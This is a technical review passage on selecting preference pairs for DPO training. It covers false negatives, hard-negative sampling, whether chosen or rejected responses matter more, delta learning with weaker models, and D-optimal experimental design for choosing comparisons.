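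Wrong labels probably explain some of the harm from difficult pairs, which did more damage in UltraFeedback, a dataset known to contain labelling errors, than in a small, clean dataset. But correcting only the labels that a reward model disputed raised Mistral-7B's length-controlled win rate by just 0.3 points. Gao and colleagues reversed the labels on the most difficult 40% of pairs in the clean dataset, and the win rate still fell. This is weaker evidence because it only rules out the possibility that most of those labels were wrong. If 40% of them had been wrong, reversing them all would have left 60% wrong.

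Gao and colleagues attribute the rest to the model's limited ability. With Qwen2.5 models, the best share of the data to train on rose from 64% at 3 billion parameters to 81% at 14 billion. This trend would fit if some pairs require distinctions that a small model cannot make, though a larger model may also tolerate wrong labels better.

*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* gives the opposite advice. The conflict is more than a difference in definitions, because both methods rank pairs by nearly the same quantity. A pair's validation loss falls as its implicit-reward margin rises. Gao and colleagues discard the half of the pairs with the smallest margins, while the difficulty-based method keeps only the 10% with the smallest margins. The difficulty-based method outperformed five other selection methods on four datasets, and it beat training on all the data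 in more than 67.5% of cases.

The two methods compute the margin with different models. Gao and colleagues use copies of the model being trained, so a small margin means this model failed to learn the preference from similar data. The difficulty-based method normally uses a separate model that has already been through preference training, so a small margin may mean only that this training did not cover the preference. The difficulty-based method also ranks pairs by signed margin, so it first selects those that the separate model ranks opposite to their labels. These pairs are the most likely to contain false negatives, and the method's theoretical argument, that uncertainty is greatest at a margin of zero, does not cover them.

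MC-PO's kernel compares candidates for one prompt, while Selective DPO compares pairs across prompts and drops the difficult pairs, so none of this is direct evidence against MC-PO. If a prompt that Selective DPO would drop has several candidate negatives, choosing an easier one might make the prompt usable.

### Drawing from the top instead of taking the hardest

If the hardest candidates are the most useful but also the most likely to be false negatives, a trainer can pick randomly among them. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Aligning Multimodal Sequential Recommendations via Robust Direct Preference Optimization with Sparse MoE* on product recommendation, where a model predicts a shopper's next purchase from earlier ones. The item the shopper bought next is the chosen response, and any other item can be the rejected response. False negatives are common because shoppers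 never saw most of the items they didn't buy.

The RoDPO method finds the 50 other items that the current model ranks highest and picks the rejected item from them with equal probability, with a new draw each time. The table gives results on Amazon's toys and games data. NDCG@5 is the average over shoppers of a score that equals $1/\log_2(\text{rank}+1)$ if the shopper's next purchase is among the model's top five items and zero otherwise.

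| Rejected item | NDCG@5 |
|---|---|
| No DPO training | 0.0495 |
| Random item | 0.0491 |
| Highest-ranked wrong item | 0.0497 |
| Random draw from the top 50 | 0.0521 |

Drawing from the top 50 improved on the model without DPO by about 5%, while the other two rules made almost no difference. Among pools of 10, 20, 50 and 100, the pool of 50 worked best. Huang and colleagues attribute the weaker result with 10 to false negatives. The comparison of rules covers only one dataset, and the scores don't include a measure of variation between runs.

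Huang and colleagues argue that language models have less need for such a rule because their rejected responses are strictly incorrect. That holds reasonably well for checkable answers but poorly for open-ended ones, where a pool may contain several good responses. So the reason for adding some randomness also applies to language models, but the number 50 does not. The toy catalogue has 11,924 items, all of which the model can score, so the top 50 is the hardest 0.4%. Someone training a language model usually has 4 to 30 candidates, and a top 50 would include all of them. Repeated draws also matter more in recommendation, where training goes over the same purchases many times and a fixed rule could penalize the same false negative each time. DPO on a language model often takes only one to three passes.

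MC-PO's kernel is the nearest equivalent for language models, since it favours hard candidates without always choosing the hardest. In Chen and colleagues' tests with five candidates, sampling did best overall, but always choosing the hardest came close. The large gap between these two methods in recommendation has not so far been found in language models.

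## Does the rejected response matter less than the chosen one?

Choosing rejected responses carefully is worth the effort only if it changes the trained model. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that it usually changes little, because the result depends mostly on the quality of the chosen responses. But other researchers have improved models by changing only the rejected responses.

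### Changing one side at a time

Pan and colleagues trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had been through SFT but not preference training. For each UltraFeedback prompt, they gathered responses from several sources, scored them with a reward model, and labelled five of them best (average score −0.93), high (−3.22), medium (−4.18), low (−4.90) and worst (−8.54). One set of DPO runs always used the best response as chosen and varied the rejected one, while another always used the worst response as rejected and varied the chosen one. The table gives length-controlled win rates in percent, averaged over three runs. The model scored 12.7 before DPO.

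| Response that varies | Low | Medium | High | Other end of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected (chosen is best) | 34.5 | 34.2 | 33.6 | 36.5 (worst) |
| Chosen (rejected is worst) | 25.8 | 26.7 | 30.9 | 36.5 (best) |

Improving the chosen response from low to best added 10.7 points, while worsening the rejected response from high to worst added 2.9, although it covered a wider range of reward. Per unit of reward, improving the chosen response had about five times the effect.

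Improving the chosen response also widens the gap between it and the rejected one, so Pan and colleagues tested the effect of chosen-response quality separately from the effect of the gap. Swapping in worse rejected responses while keeping the same chosen ones added only 0.8 to 1.4 points. Better chosen responses added 7.1 to 8.7 points with the gap held roughly constant, even though the rejected responses also improved.

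The imbalance is much smaller on other benchmarks. Pan and colleagues also tested the models on mathematics (GSM8K), following checkable instructions (IFEval), truthfulness (TruthfulQA) and general knowledge (MMLU, a multiple-choice exam). The next table shows the average of those four scores and includes results for Open Assistant 2, a smaller dataset.

| Dataset | Change | AlpacaEval 2 | Mean of the other four |
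|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Rejected: high to worst | 33.6 → 36.5 | 69.1 → 71.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Chosen: low to best | 25.8 → 36.5 | 68.3 → 71.2 |
| Open Assistant 2 | Rejected: high to worst | 19.6 → 20.9 | 65.2 → 65.5 |
| Open Assistant 2 | Chosen: low to best | 15.2 → 20.9 | 63.1 → 65.5 |

On UltraFeedback, changing the rejected response moved scores on the other four benchmarks by 2.1 points, and changing the chosen response moved them by 2.9. The UltraFeedback scores for AlpacaEval 2, MMLU and IFEval rise at every step as the rejected response goes from high quality to worst, although Pan and colleagues report no steady trend. The Open Assistant 2 results fit their conclusion better. Much of the evidence that the chosen response dominates therefore comes from one benchmark, which measures how much a judge likes the model's answers.

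A rejected response's reward also doesn't show where the response came from, which can matter more. When Pan and colleagues replaced 10% of the rejected responses with ones from the starting model itself, the length-controlled win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4%, a larger gain than they got from any change in the rejected responses' quality. With poorer chosen responses, the same replacement gained at most 2 points. Their procedure as written could also have improved the chosen responses, because it lets the model's own response become the chosen one if it scores higher than the original, but the average chosen score they report did not change.

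### The policy that DPO converges to

The theoretical argument of Pan and colleagues starts from the distributions behind the two responses. Suppose the chosen response comes from a distribution $\pi_w$ and the rejected one, independently, from $\pi_l$. Two responses $a$ and $b$ can then appear in either order. Among the pairs that contain both, the share with $a$ as chosen is

$$\frac{\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)}{\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)+\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)} = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\pi_w(a)}{\pi_l(a)} - \log\frac{\pi_w(b)}{\pi_l(b)}\right).$$

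This has the form of the Bradley–Terry model, with $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$ as the reward. DPO fits its implicit reward to it, and with unlimited data it reaches

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Pan and colleagues point out that a response $\pi_w$ almost never produces ends up with almost no probability, whether $\pi_l$ produces it often or only sometimes. Making the rejected responses worse or more varied may therefore change nothing. They add that if $\beta = 1$ and the rejected responses come from the reference policy, the formula reduces to $\pi_w$, so the model can only be as good as its chosen responses.

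The formula supports the first point better than the second. Among responses that $\pi_w$ produces, both distributions matter equally, since halving a response's probability under $\pi_l$ has the same effect as doubling it under $\pi_w$. Pan and colleagues trained with $\beta = 0.1$, not 1, which makes the exponent 10. A response twice as common among the chosen as among the rejected therefore gains a factor of 1,024 before normalization. The optimum can go far beyond the chosen responses, much as the model trained on three-heading answers wrote 81 headings.

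They also prove that DPO never changes the probability of a response missing from the data. The proof assumes that training adjusts each response separately, whereas a real network shares its parameters between responses. In experiments by Razin and colleagues, "Yes" became more likely after training on a pair that contained only "No" and "Never".

Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, work backwards from a desired policy to the rejected responses that would produce it. They assume that the chosen responses come from the reference policy, since developers often fine-tune the reference policy on those same responses. To reach a target policy $\pi^*$, the rejected responses must then follow

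$$\pi_l(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi^*(y)}\right)^{\beta}.$$

Setting $\pi_w = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ in Pan and colleagues' formula and solving for $\pi_l$ gives the same result. Won and colleagues present this result as a way to resolve the dispute over whether rejected responses should be very bad or close to the chosen ones. Here is the formula worked out, in percent, for a made-up prompt with three possible responses.

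| Response | Reference policy | Target policy | Rejected, β = 1 | Rejected, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 50 | 80 | 18.2 | 46.4 |
| Fair | 30 | 15 | 35.0 | 31.3 |
| Bad | 20 | 5 | 46.7 | 22.3 |

With $\beta = 1$, the bad response is the most common rejected response, but with $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal rejected responses look almost like the reference policy's output, and nearly half of them are the good response. In pairs that contain the good and the bad response, the good one is chosen only 55% of the time. A small $\beta$ turns this slight imbalance into a large change in the policy, so a stronger contrast would overshoot the target.

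No developer would want to build such a dataset, because of practical limits that the theorem leaves out. The theorem assumes enough pairs to average away the 45% that point the wrong way, a policy that can represent any distribution, and training that runs until the loss reaches its minimum. It also requires the target policy's probabilities, which training is supposed to find. Developers also usually choose the best of several responses rather than a random one. Won and colleagues confirmed the prediction on synthetic distributions over a fixed set of classes, where DPO came closer to the target than four other losses, including SimPO.

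The formula becomes more practical if the target is the RLHF solution for a reward $r$ with the same $\beta$, because the factor $(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi^*)^\beta$ is then proportional to $e^{-r}$. A trainer would pick the chosen response at random from the reference policy's output and draw the rejected one with weights $e^{-r}$. Three candidates with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 would be rejected with probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. This is a softer version of rejecting the lowest-scoring response, and the opposite of the weighting in HPS. But the optimum depends only on the ratio $\pi_w/\pi_l$, so weighting the chosen responses by $e^{r/2}$ and the rejected ones by $e^{-r/2}$ would lead to the same policy. In theory, then, neither side matters more than the other.

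### When DPO becomes supervised fine-tuning

Pan and colleagues make a stronger claim about one kind of online training, in which the chosen responses stay fixed and the current policy supplies a fresh rejected response at every step. They show that DPO then nearly reduces to SFT on the chosen responses. The reason is that a random response from the policy gives no push on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

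At the first training step every margin is zero, so all pairs have the same weight and the rejected half of the gradient cancels exactly. Later the weight $\sigma(-m)$ varies with each pair's margin $m$. Pan and colleagues approximate it by $\tfrac12 - \tfrac{m}{4}$ and find that the remaining gradient is the SFT gradient plus a small penalty for leaving the reference policy. The approximation is good near zero but inaccurate for well-learned pairs. At a margin of 4 it gives −0.5, while the true weight is 0.02.

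The argument depends on where a response comes from, not on whether it is chosen or rejected. If the policy supplied the chosen responses and another source the rejected ones, the pushes from the chosen responses would average to zero instead, and the model would learn only from the rejected ones. If the policy writes both responses and a judge picks the better one, the two pushes average to zero before the judge sorts them, so after sorting they must be equal and opposite on average. DPO subtracts the rejected push from the chosen one, so each side contributes exactly half of the update at the first step.

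The result also doesn't apply when the rejected response is selected by score. The lowest-scoring of five responses from the policy is not a random sample, so its gradient does not average to zero.

To test the theorem, Pan and colleagues used the "best" responses for both SFT and online DPO. Their DPO runs with the "worst" responses as negatives used the same chosen responses, which allows a three-way comparison.

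| Training on the best responses | UltraFeedback, AlpacaEval 2 | UltraFeedback, other four | Open Assistant 2, AlpacaEval 2 | Open Assistant 2, other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.7 | 65.0 | 12.7 | 65.0 |
| SFT | 35.8 | 68.1 | 18.7 | 64.4 |
| DPO, rejected from the current policy | 37.6 | 68.6 | 19.0 | 64.6 |
| DPO, rejected is worst | 36.5 | 71.2 | 20.9 | 65.5 |

SFT and online DPO perform similarly, as the theorem predicts. But with UltraFeedback, DPO with fixed, bad negatives beats both by about 3 points on the other four benchmarks, and with Open Assistant 2 it is the only method that doesn't lower scores on them. The chosen responses were identical, so the difference must come from the rejected responses or how the loss used them.

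### Training mainly on negatives

In the reverse of Pan and colleagues' setting, only the rejected responses carry outside information. Geng and colleagues tried something close to this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the model's own responses as chosen and those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family as rejected. The model averaged 63.9 on eight benchmarks before training. SFT on its own responses lowered the average to 62.7, while DPO raised it to 64.3. DPO with the pairs reversed lowered it to 63.2. The gain is small, but the chosen responses contained nothing the model could not already write. The cancellation is only approximate here, because Geng and colleagues took the most probable token at each step instead of sampling.

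Duan, Yi and colleagues had built a method on this idea in *Negating Negatives* (2024). Their Distributional Dispreference Optimization needs human labels only for harmful responses, and it contrasts each one with several of the model's own responses instead of a chosen response. They replaced the chosen responses because, they argued, the preferred answers in safety datasets are often poor too, and imitating them can teach harmful behaviour. The model's own responses also stabilize training. A loss that only lowered the probability of bad responses could keep falling without limit while the model's language became incoherent.

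In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025), Zhu, Xia and colleagues later trained models on math problems by penalizing wrong solutions without rewarding right ones. The models solved more problems than before, whether given one attempt or many, and often matched models trained on both kinds of solution. Because this was reinforcement learning with fresh samples and an automatic checker, it does not show that DPO could work without chosen responses. In the endpoint-probing study by Wang and colleagues, dropping the chosen half of the DPO loss late in training lowered the win rate.

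### Learning from two weak responses

The delta learning hypothesis is that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two responses even when neither is as good as its own. Geng and colleagues define it by two conditions. SFT on the chosen response must not help, because that response is no better than what the model can already do, but preference training on the pair must still improve the model beyond the chosen response's level.

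DPO also worked with an even weaker pair of models than the 3- and 1.5-billion-parameter pair that matched the Tülu 3 data. Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 0.5 billion parameters average 45.8 and 34.3 on 11 benchmarks, but training on their responses raised Tülu-3-8B-SFT's average from 57.2 to 59.3.

Geng and colleagues tested how large the difference in quality must be by training the same model separately on each of the 21 pairings of seven Qwen2.5 models, which ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The larger model in each pair always supplied the chosen response, and GPT-4o rated each model's responses from 1 to 5. Benchmark scores rose with the average difference in rating up to about 0.55 and then levelled off. The trained model became worse than before training in two runs, where the 72-billion-parameter model's responses were paired with those of the 32- and 14-billion-parameter models.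 In both runs, the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses fell. Geng and colleagues suspect that when the rejected response is much better than what the trained model can write, lowering its probability removes good behaviour.

The levelling-off could explain why Pan and colleagues saw so little effect from worse rejected responses, since their pairs may already have been past the point where a wider gap helps. But the two groups disagree about the chosen response, even though they trained the same starting model. Geng and colleagues found that better chosen responses stopped helping once they came from a model about as good as the one in training. The Tülu 3 data had better chosen responses than Geng and colleagues' own data (4.44 against 3.98 out of 5) but gave a lower AlpacaEval 2 score (32.8 against 36.1). Pan and colleagues found that better chosen responses kept helping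 throughout the range they tested.

Part of the conflict may come from the range of response quality each group covered. UltraFeedback includes responses from old, weak models, so many of the "low" and "medium" chosen responses were probably worse than what the starting model could write. Geng and colleagues also found that chosen quality matters in that range, since their weakest source of chosen responses gave the smallest gain relative to the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses. To test chosen quality, they also paired each chosen model with the best available rejected model, whereas Pan and colleagues held the rejected response fixed.

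Geng and colleagues give a proof for a much simpler learner, a logistic regression that sorts random points into two classes. A student has parameters $\theta_0$, the true rule is $\theta^*$, and two teachers $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$ label each point $x$ with 0 or 1. Training raises the probability of the better teacher's label $y_c$ and lowers that of the worse teacher's label $y_r$. Each update is proportional to $(y_c - y_r)\,x$, which is zero whenever the teachers agree, so mistakes that they share cancel out. The average update points along

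$$\frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert} - \frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}.$$

The better teacher is more closely aligned with $\theta^*$, so this difference always has a component towards $\theta^*$, however poor both teachers are. Its other component comes from the teachers' errors, which could reinforce the student's own. This rarely happens in a space with many dimensions, because random errors there are nearly at right angles. For a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, the theorem guarantees that at least 90% of random teacher pairs can improve the student once there are more than 2,000 dimensions. Training must also stop before the teachers' errors build up.

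The argument's weak point is its assumption that irrelevant differences are random. Two models from one family share training data and tendencies, and the smaller may differ from the larger in the same irrelevant way on every prompt, in which case the difference would not cancel out.

### Weaker models in open training recipes

*Olmo 3* uses delta learning for both its reasoning model and its ordinary chat model, and cites SmolLM3, another open model from 2025, as an earlier example of pairing a capable model with a weaker one. For the reasoning data, the chosen responses came from Qwen3 32B, which averages 83.2 on the paper's benchmarks, and the rejected ones came from Qwen3 0.6B, which averages 35.1. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo model fell from 70.3 to 64.5 after SFT on the chosen responses and rose to 72.9 after DPO on the pairs.

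By these scores the chosen responses were not weak, so this is not a pure test of the hypothesis. The developers think the model had already seen better reasoning texts during SFT, which would explain why imitation no longer helped. The DPO model was also a better starting point for reinforcement learning. One run from it ended at 74.1, compared with 71.9 for one run from the SFT model.

The tests on the chat model give more direct evidence about rejected responses. In the developers' older method, GPT scores responses from a pool of models. They switched to a better judge and stronger models, but this brought no gain on average. They suspected that the responses were now all so good that the pairs had little contrast, so they made the rejected ones worse.

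| Preference data | Mean of nine benchmarks | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 51.9 | 23.8 |
| Older data, from OLMo 2 | 55.5 | 35.2 |
| Better judge and stronger models | 55.4 | 47.5 |
| … with weaker models always in the pool | 56.3 | 44.4 |
| … and the lowest-scored response rejected | 57.4 | 47.0 |
| Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B | 57.6 | 46.1 |
| Both kinds of pairs | 60.4 | 49.8 |

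Using worse rejected responses raised the average score by 2 points, with gains in programming, reasoning and knowledge but none on AlpacaEval 2. Someone who looked only at AlpacaEval 2, where Pan and colleagues found their largest effects, would have concluded that the rejected response hardly matters. Combining both kinds of pairs added another 2.8 points, about two-thirds of which came from one reasoning benchmark, BigBench-Hard.

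Curci and colleagues had much less success using weaker models to write the rejected responses. They trained six models, of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, with Qwen3-4B's responses as chosen and Qwen3-0.6B's as rejected. Half of the models got worse, and the rest gained little or nothing. Judge-ranked responses from many models improved all six on average. Qwen3-4B did write better responses than Qwen3-0.6B, so a real difference in quality was not enough to produce substantial gains.

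During training, the models ranked the fixed-pair responses correctly far more often than the judge-ranked ones, by about 27 percentage points. Curci and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to recognize which model wrote a response. In the Qwen3 pairs, they could do this by length, because the larger model's answer was longer about 82% of the time. Two OLMo 2 models wrote answers of similar length, but a simple classifier could still tell them apart by formatting such as bold text. It ranked 83% of their response pairs correctly on mathematics problems, and it separated another pair of models perfectly. Drawing responses from nine models, still without a judge, raised the average gain for Gemma2-2B from 0.8 to 2.0 points. Three of the four models tested improved in this way, but all still did much worse than with the judge-ranked data.

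One of the model pairs that Curci and colleagues tried was Qwen3 32B with Qwen3 0.6B, the same as in Olmo 3, so the choice of models can't explain the different results. But the training differed. The Olmo 3 developers limited the length difference between chosen and rejected responses to 100 tokens in their chat data, and they tuned the number of preference pairs because some scores fell after 75,000 to 100,000. Curci and colleagues always trained on 128,000 preference pairs, although they normalized the loss by length and tuned the learning rate and $\beta$. Models trained on responses from a fixed model pair may learn something useful early on and mostly style later, which would agree with the early stopping that Geng and colleagues' proof requires.

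It is also unclear which differences between the chosen and rejected responses are useful. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) reports DPO runs on an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model, using pairs of solutions that a 4-billion-parameter model wrote for 3,500 mathematics problems. Training helped when the chosen solution was correct and the rejected one incorrect, but also when both were correct, both were incorrect, or the incorrect one was chosen over the correct one. The four averages ranged from 71.9% to 73.0%, compared with about 71.1% before training. A rejected solution evidently doesn't have to be wrong to be useful. But since even the reversed pairs helped, some of the gain may not depend on which response was better.

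## How does optimal experimental design measure the information in a comparison?

The selection rules described so far rate a preference pair by its scores, its difficulty or the quality of its responses. Most don't account for whether the training set already contains similar pairs. Optimal experimental design treats a comparison as a measurement of the model's unknown parameters, and its value depends on the measurements the trainer already has.

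### Choosing measurements before making them

Suppose a scientist wants to fit a straight line, $y = a + bx$, to noisy observations, and can observe $y$ at any $x$ between −1 and 1. Placing half of the observations at each end gives an estimate of the slope with a third of the variance that spreading them evenly would give. The scientist can work this out before observing anything, because the precision depends on the values of $x$ and not on the results.

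Harman and Rosa (2025), in *Removal of Redundant Candidate Points for the Exact D-Optimal Design Problem*, set out the general problem. An experimenter has $N$ candidate measurements and describes each by a vector $f_i$ with $m$ entries, one for each unknown parameter. For the straight line, $f = (1, x)$. If a share $w_i$ of the measurements goes to candidate $i$, the information matrix is

$$M(w) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, f_i f_i^{\top}.$$

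Optimal experimental design usually measures the information in a comparison as the Fisher information per measurement, up to a constant. Fisher information is the expected curvature of the negative log-likelihood at the true parameters. Where the curvature is high, a small change in the parameters makes the data much less likely, so the data determine the parameters closely. The inverse of the total Fisher information approximates the covariance matrix of the estimates.

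To compare designs, the experimenter must reduce this matrix to a single number. D-optimality, which Abraham Wald introduced in 1943, chooses the design with the largest determinant. The parameter values compatible with the data form roughly an ellipsoid whose volume is proportional to one over the square root of the determinant, so the D-optimal design gives the smallest ellipsoid. An advantage of the determinant is that the best design doesn't depend on the units of the features, because changing a feature's units multiplies every design's determinant by the same constant. A-optimality instead minimizes the sum of the parameters' variances. *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (2025) uses a variant of A-optimality to learn preferences between prompts.

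If the shares can be any fractions, finding the D-optimal design is a convex problem, which computers solve well. A theorem that Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1960 gives a test for the solution. The variance of the prediction for candidate $i$ is proportional to $f_i^{\top} M(w)^{-1} f_i$, and a design is D-optimal exactly when

$$\max_i\; f_i^{\top} M(w)^{-1} f_i = m.$$

With half the observations at each end of the line, the expression equals $1 + x^2$. Its maximum is 2, the number of parameters, so the design is optimal. With observations spread evenly it equals $1 + 3x^2$, which reaches 4.

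The theorem also means that a D-optimal design has the smallest worst-case prediction variance. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) describes the theorem's geometric meaning in terms of the smallest ellipsoid that contains all the candidate vectors. A D-optimal design uses only candidates on the surface of this ellipsoid. It therefore favours extreme cases, which are efficient if the model is right but poor for detecting that it is wrong, as when the scientist observes only the two ends of the line and misses a curve in the middle.

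A trainer has to choose whole comparisons, which is much harder than choosing fractions of them. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 pairs out of 100, so practical methods find a good set rather than the best one.

### The information in one preference pair

Kveton and colleagues apply this theory to DPO. They assume a log-linear policy,

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto \exp\!\big(\phi(x,y)^{\top}\theta\big),$$

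where $\phi(x,y)$ is a list of $d$ fixed features of the prompt and response. For two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, let $\phi = \phi(x,y_1) - \phi(x,y_2)$ be the difference between their features. The normalizing constants cancel, and the implicit-reward margin of $y_1$ over $y_2$ becomes

$$m = \beta\,(\phi^{\top}\theta - b), \qquad b = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}.$$

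The policy predicts that a judge prefers $y_1$ with probability $p = \sigma(m)$. Let $s$ be 1 if the judge does prefer $y_1$ and 0 otherwise. The DPO loss for the pair is then $\ell = -s\log p - (1-s)\log(1-p)$. Since the derivative of $\sigma$ is $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, the first and second derivatives of the loss are

$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell = \beta\,(p - s)\,\phi, \qquad \nabla^2_\theta\, \ell = \beta^2\, p(1-p)\,\phi\phi^{\top}.$$

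The second derivative is the pair's contribution to the Fisher information. It does not depend on the label $s$, so a trainer can compute it before anyone judges the pair. The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest, at 0.25, when the policy assigns both responses the same probability of winning. The matrix $\phi\phi^{\top}$ represents how much the responses differ and in which features, so comparing two responses with identical features adds no information.

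A comparison can be most informative when one response is strongly favored. Suppose there is a single parameter and $b = 0$, so the margin $m$ is proportional to $\phi$. The information is then proportional to $m^2 p(1-p)$, which peaks at a margin of 2.4, where $p$ is about 0.92. Pairs closer to 50% have less certain outcomes, but their responses also differ less in the feature that the trainer wants to measure. The theory therefore doesn't support a general rule of choosing either small or large margins.

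If $y_1$ is the chosen response, the DPO gradient weights the pair by $\sigma(-m) = 1-p$. The table compares this weight with the information weight $p(1-p)$.

| Predicted chance that the chosen response wins | Gradient weight, 1 − p | Information weight, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

A badly misranked pair has 49 times the gradient weight of a correctly ranked one, but the same information weight. The connection lies in the square of the gradient. Before the judgement, the policy expects $s = 1$ with probability $p$, so the average squared gradient weight is

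$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)\,p^2 = p(1-p).$$

The large gradient in the last row occurs only if the judge gives a label that the policy considered 2% likely. The information weight averages over both possible labels, while the gradient weight describes the update after the label is known. The difficulty-based method takes misranked pairs first, so it favors pairs with a large gradient weight. D-optimal selection ranks those pairs low unless their features are unusual.

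*Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues) extends optimal designs from pairs of responses to lists. The Plackett–Luce model generalizes Bradley–Terry to such lists.

### Picking pairs one at a time

Let $H$ be the total information from the pairs selected so far. Adding another pair multiplies the determinant of $H$ by $1 + \beta^2 p(1-p)\,\phi^{\top}H^{-1}\phi$, so the logarithm of the determinant grows by

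$$\text{gain} = \log\!\big(1 + \beta^2\, p(1-p)\,\phi^{\top}H^{-1}\phi\big).$$

The term $\phi^{\top}H^{-1}\phi$ is the current variance of the estimate of $\phi^{\top}\theta$. It is large when the two responses differ in a way that the pairs selected so far barely cover.

As an example, take $\beta = 1$, two features, and

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

which means that the trainer has four times as much information about the first parameter as about the second. The table compares three candidate pairs. Its last column gives each gain after the trainer has taken the pair (0, 1), with that pair's own row showing the gain from an exact duplicate.

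| Feature difference φ | p | p(1 − p) | φᵀH⁻¹φ | Gain | Gain after taking (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.061 | 0.061 |
| (0, 1) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.223 | 0.182 |
| (0, 2) | 0.98 | 0.0196 | 4 | 0.075 | 0.061 |

The pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1) have equally uncertain outcomes, but (0, 1) gains almost four times as much information because it tests the less certain parameter. (0, 2) tests the same parameter with twice the contrast, but its outcome is almost certain under the policy. Adding (0, 1) raises the determinant from 4 to 5 and shrinks the area of the ellipse by 11%. After that, a duplicate of (0, 1) would gain less than the first copy did, and the gain from (0, 2) would also fall, while the gain from (1, 0) would stay the same. If the pool held many copies of (0, 1), the trainer would take 12 of them before (1, 0) offered an equal gain.

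Greedy selection takes the pair with the highest gain, updates $H$ and repeats. It works well because selecting other pairs first never increases a pair's gain, a property called submodularity. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues cite a classic result that greedy selection achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or 63%, of the best possible value of a submodular function. Here that function is the logarithm of the determinant, so if the best selection multiplied the determinant by a million, greedy selection would be guaranteed only to multiply it by about 6,200. The guarantee also requires the pairs' vectors to stay fixed during selection.

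Kveton and colleagues build two algorithms on this rule. Active DPO (ADPO) is for pairs that nobody has judged yet. It starts with $H_0 = \gamma I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\gamma$ a positive number, so that the determinant is not zero. In each round it does the following:

1. It fits $\theta$ to the labels collected so far.
2. It uses this estimate to compute $p$ for the remaining candidates.
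3. It selects the pair with the highest gain and requests a judgement.
4. It adds the pair's information to $H$.

After $n$ rounds, the trainer runs DPO on the selected pairs. ADPO+ is for pairs that already have labels, when there are too many to train on them all. It fits $\theta$ once, to the whole dataset, and uses that estimate for every selection. The 63% guarantee applies directly to ADPO+ but does not strictly cover ADPO, which revises $p$ as labels arrive.

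ADPO+ fits a model to all the data so that the language model can be trained on only part of it. This saves computation because, with fixed features, the fit is only a logistic regression, which takes far less computation than training a language model. Kveton and colleagues also reduce the computation needed for selection by refitting $\theta$ only when the number of labels reaches a power of two, and by looking for the best pair in a random sample of 256 candidates rather than in the whole pool.

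The starting value $\gamma$ affects how strongly the algorithm avoids redundant pairs. Stanford's *Action*, a textbook chapter on decisions under uncertain preferences, derives the same kind of matrix from Bayesian statistics, where the starting matrix represents prior knowledge of the parameters. Setting $\gamma$ large compared with the information in each pair is therefore like assuming that the parameters are already well known. With $\beta = 0.1$, $\gamma = 1$ and a feature difference of length 1, the gain from an evenly matched pair is 0.0025, and the gain from an exact duplicate is only a quarter of a percent smaller, so the algorithm would barely penalize redundancy.

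### Estimating the weight before knowing the parameters

For the straight line, the scientist could compute the best design without knowing the slope. With preferences, $p$ depends on the parameters that the comparisons are meant to estimate. ADPO uses its current estimate of those parameters instead, which statisticians call a plug-in. *Greedy Active Learning Algorithm for Logistic Regression Models* (2018) describes such designs as only "locally optimal", meaning that they are optimal if the estimate is right.

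A confidently wrong policy gives a low rank to the comparisons that could correct it. In the example, the pair (0, 2) had a gain of 0.075 because the policy expected one response to win 98% of the time. If the true probability were 0.5, the gain would be $\log 2 = 0.693$, the highest in the pool.

Kveton and colleagues guard against this by subtracting three standard errors from the margin's absolute value before computing the weight, replacing any negative result with zero. For (0, 2), the margin is 3.9 and the standard error is $\sqrt{4} = 2$. The adjusted margin is zero, the weight rises to 0.25, and the pair moves from second place to first. Early in training, when standard errors are large, most weights will be close to 0.25, and the algorithm mainly selects pairs with large and unfamiliar feature differences. In their tests, removing the adjustment made no major difference to the trends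 as the number of pairs grew.

Some designs leave out $p(1-p)$ and treat preferences as if they followed a linear model. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) argues that such designs are not guaranteed to be optimal. However, they avoid the plug-in problem, because the information depends only on the features.

### What the error bound covers
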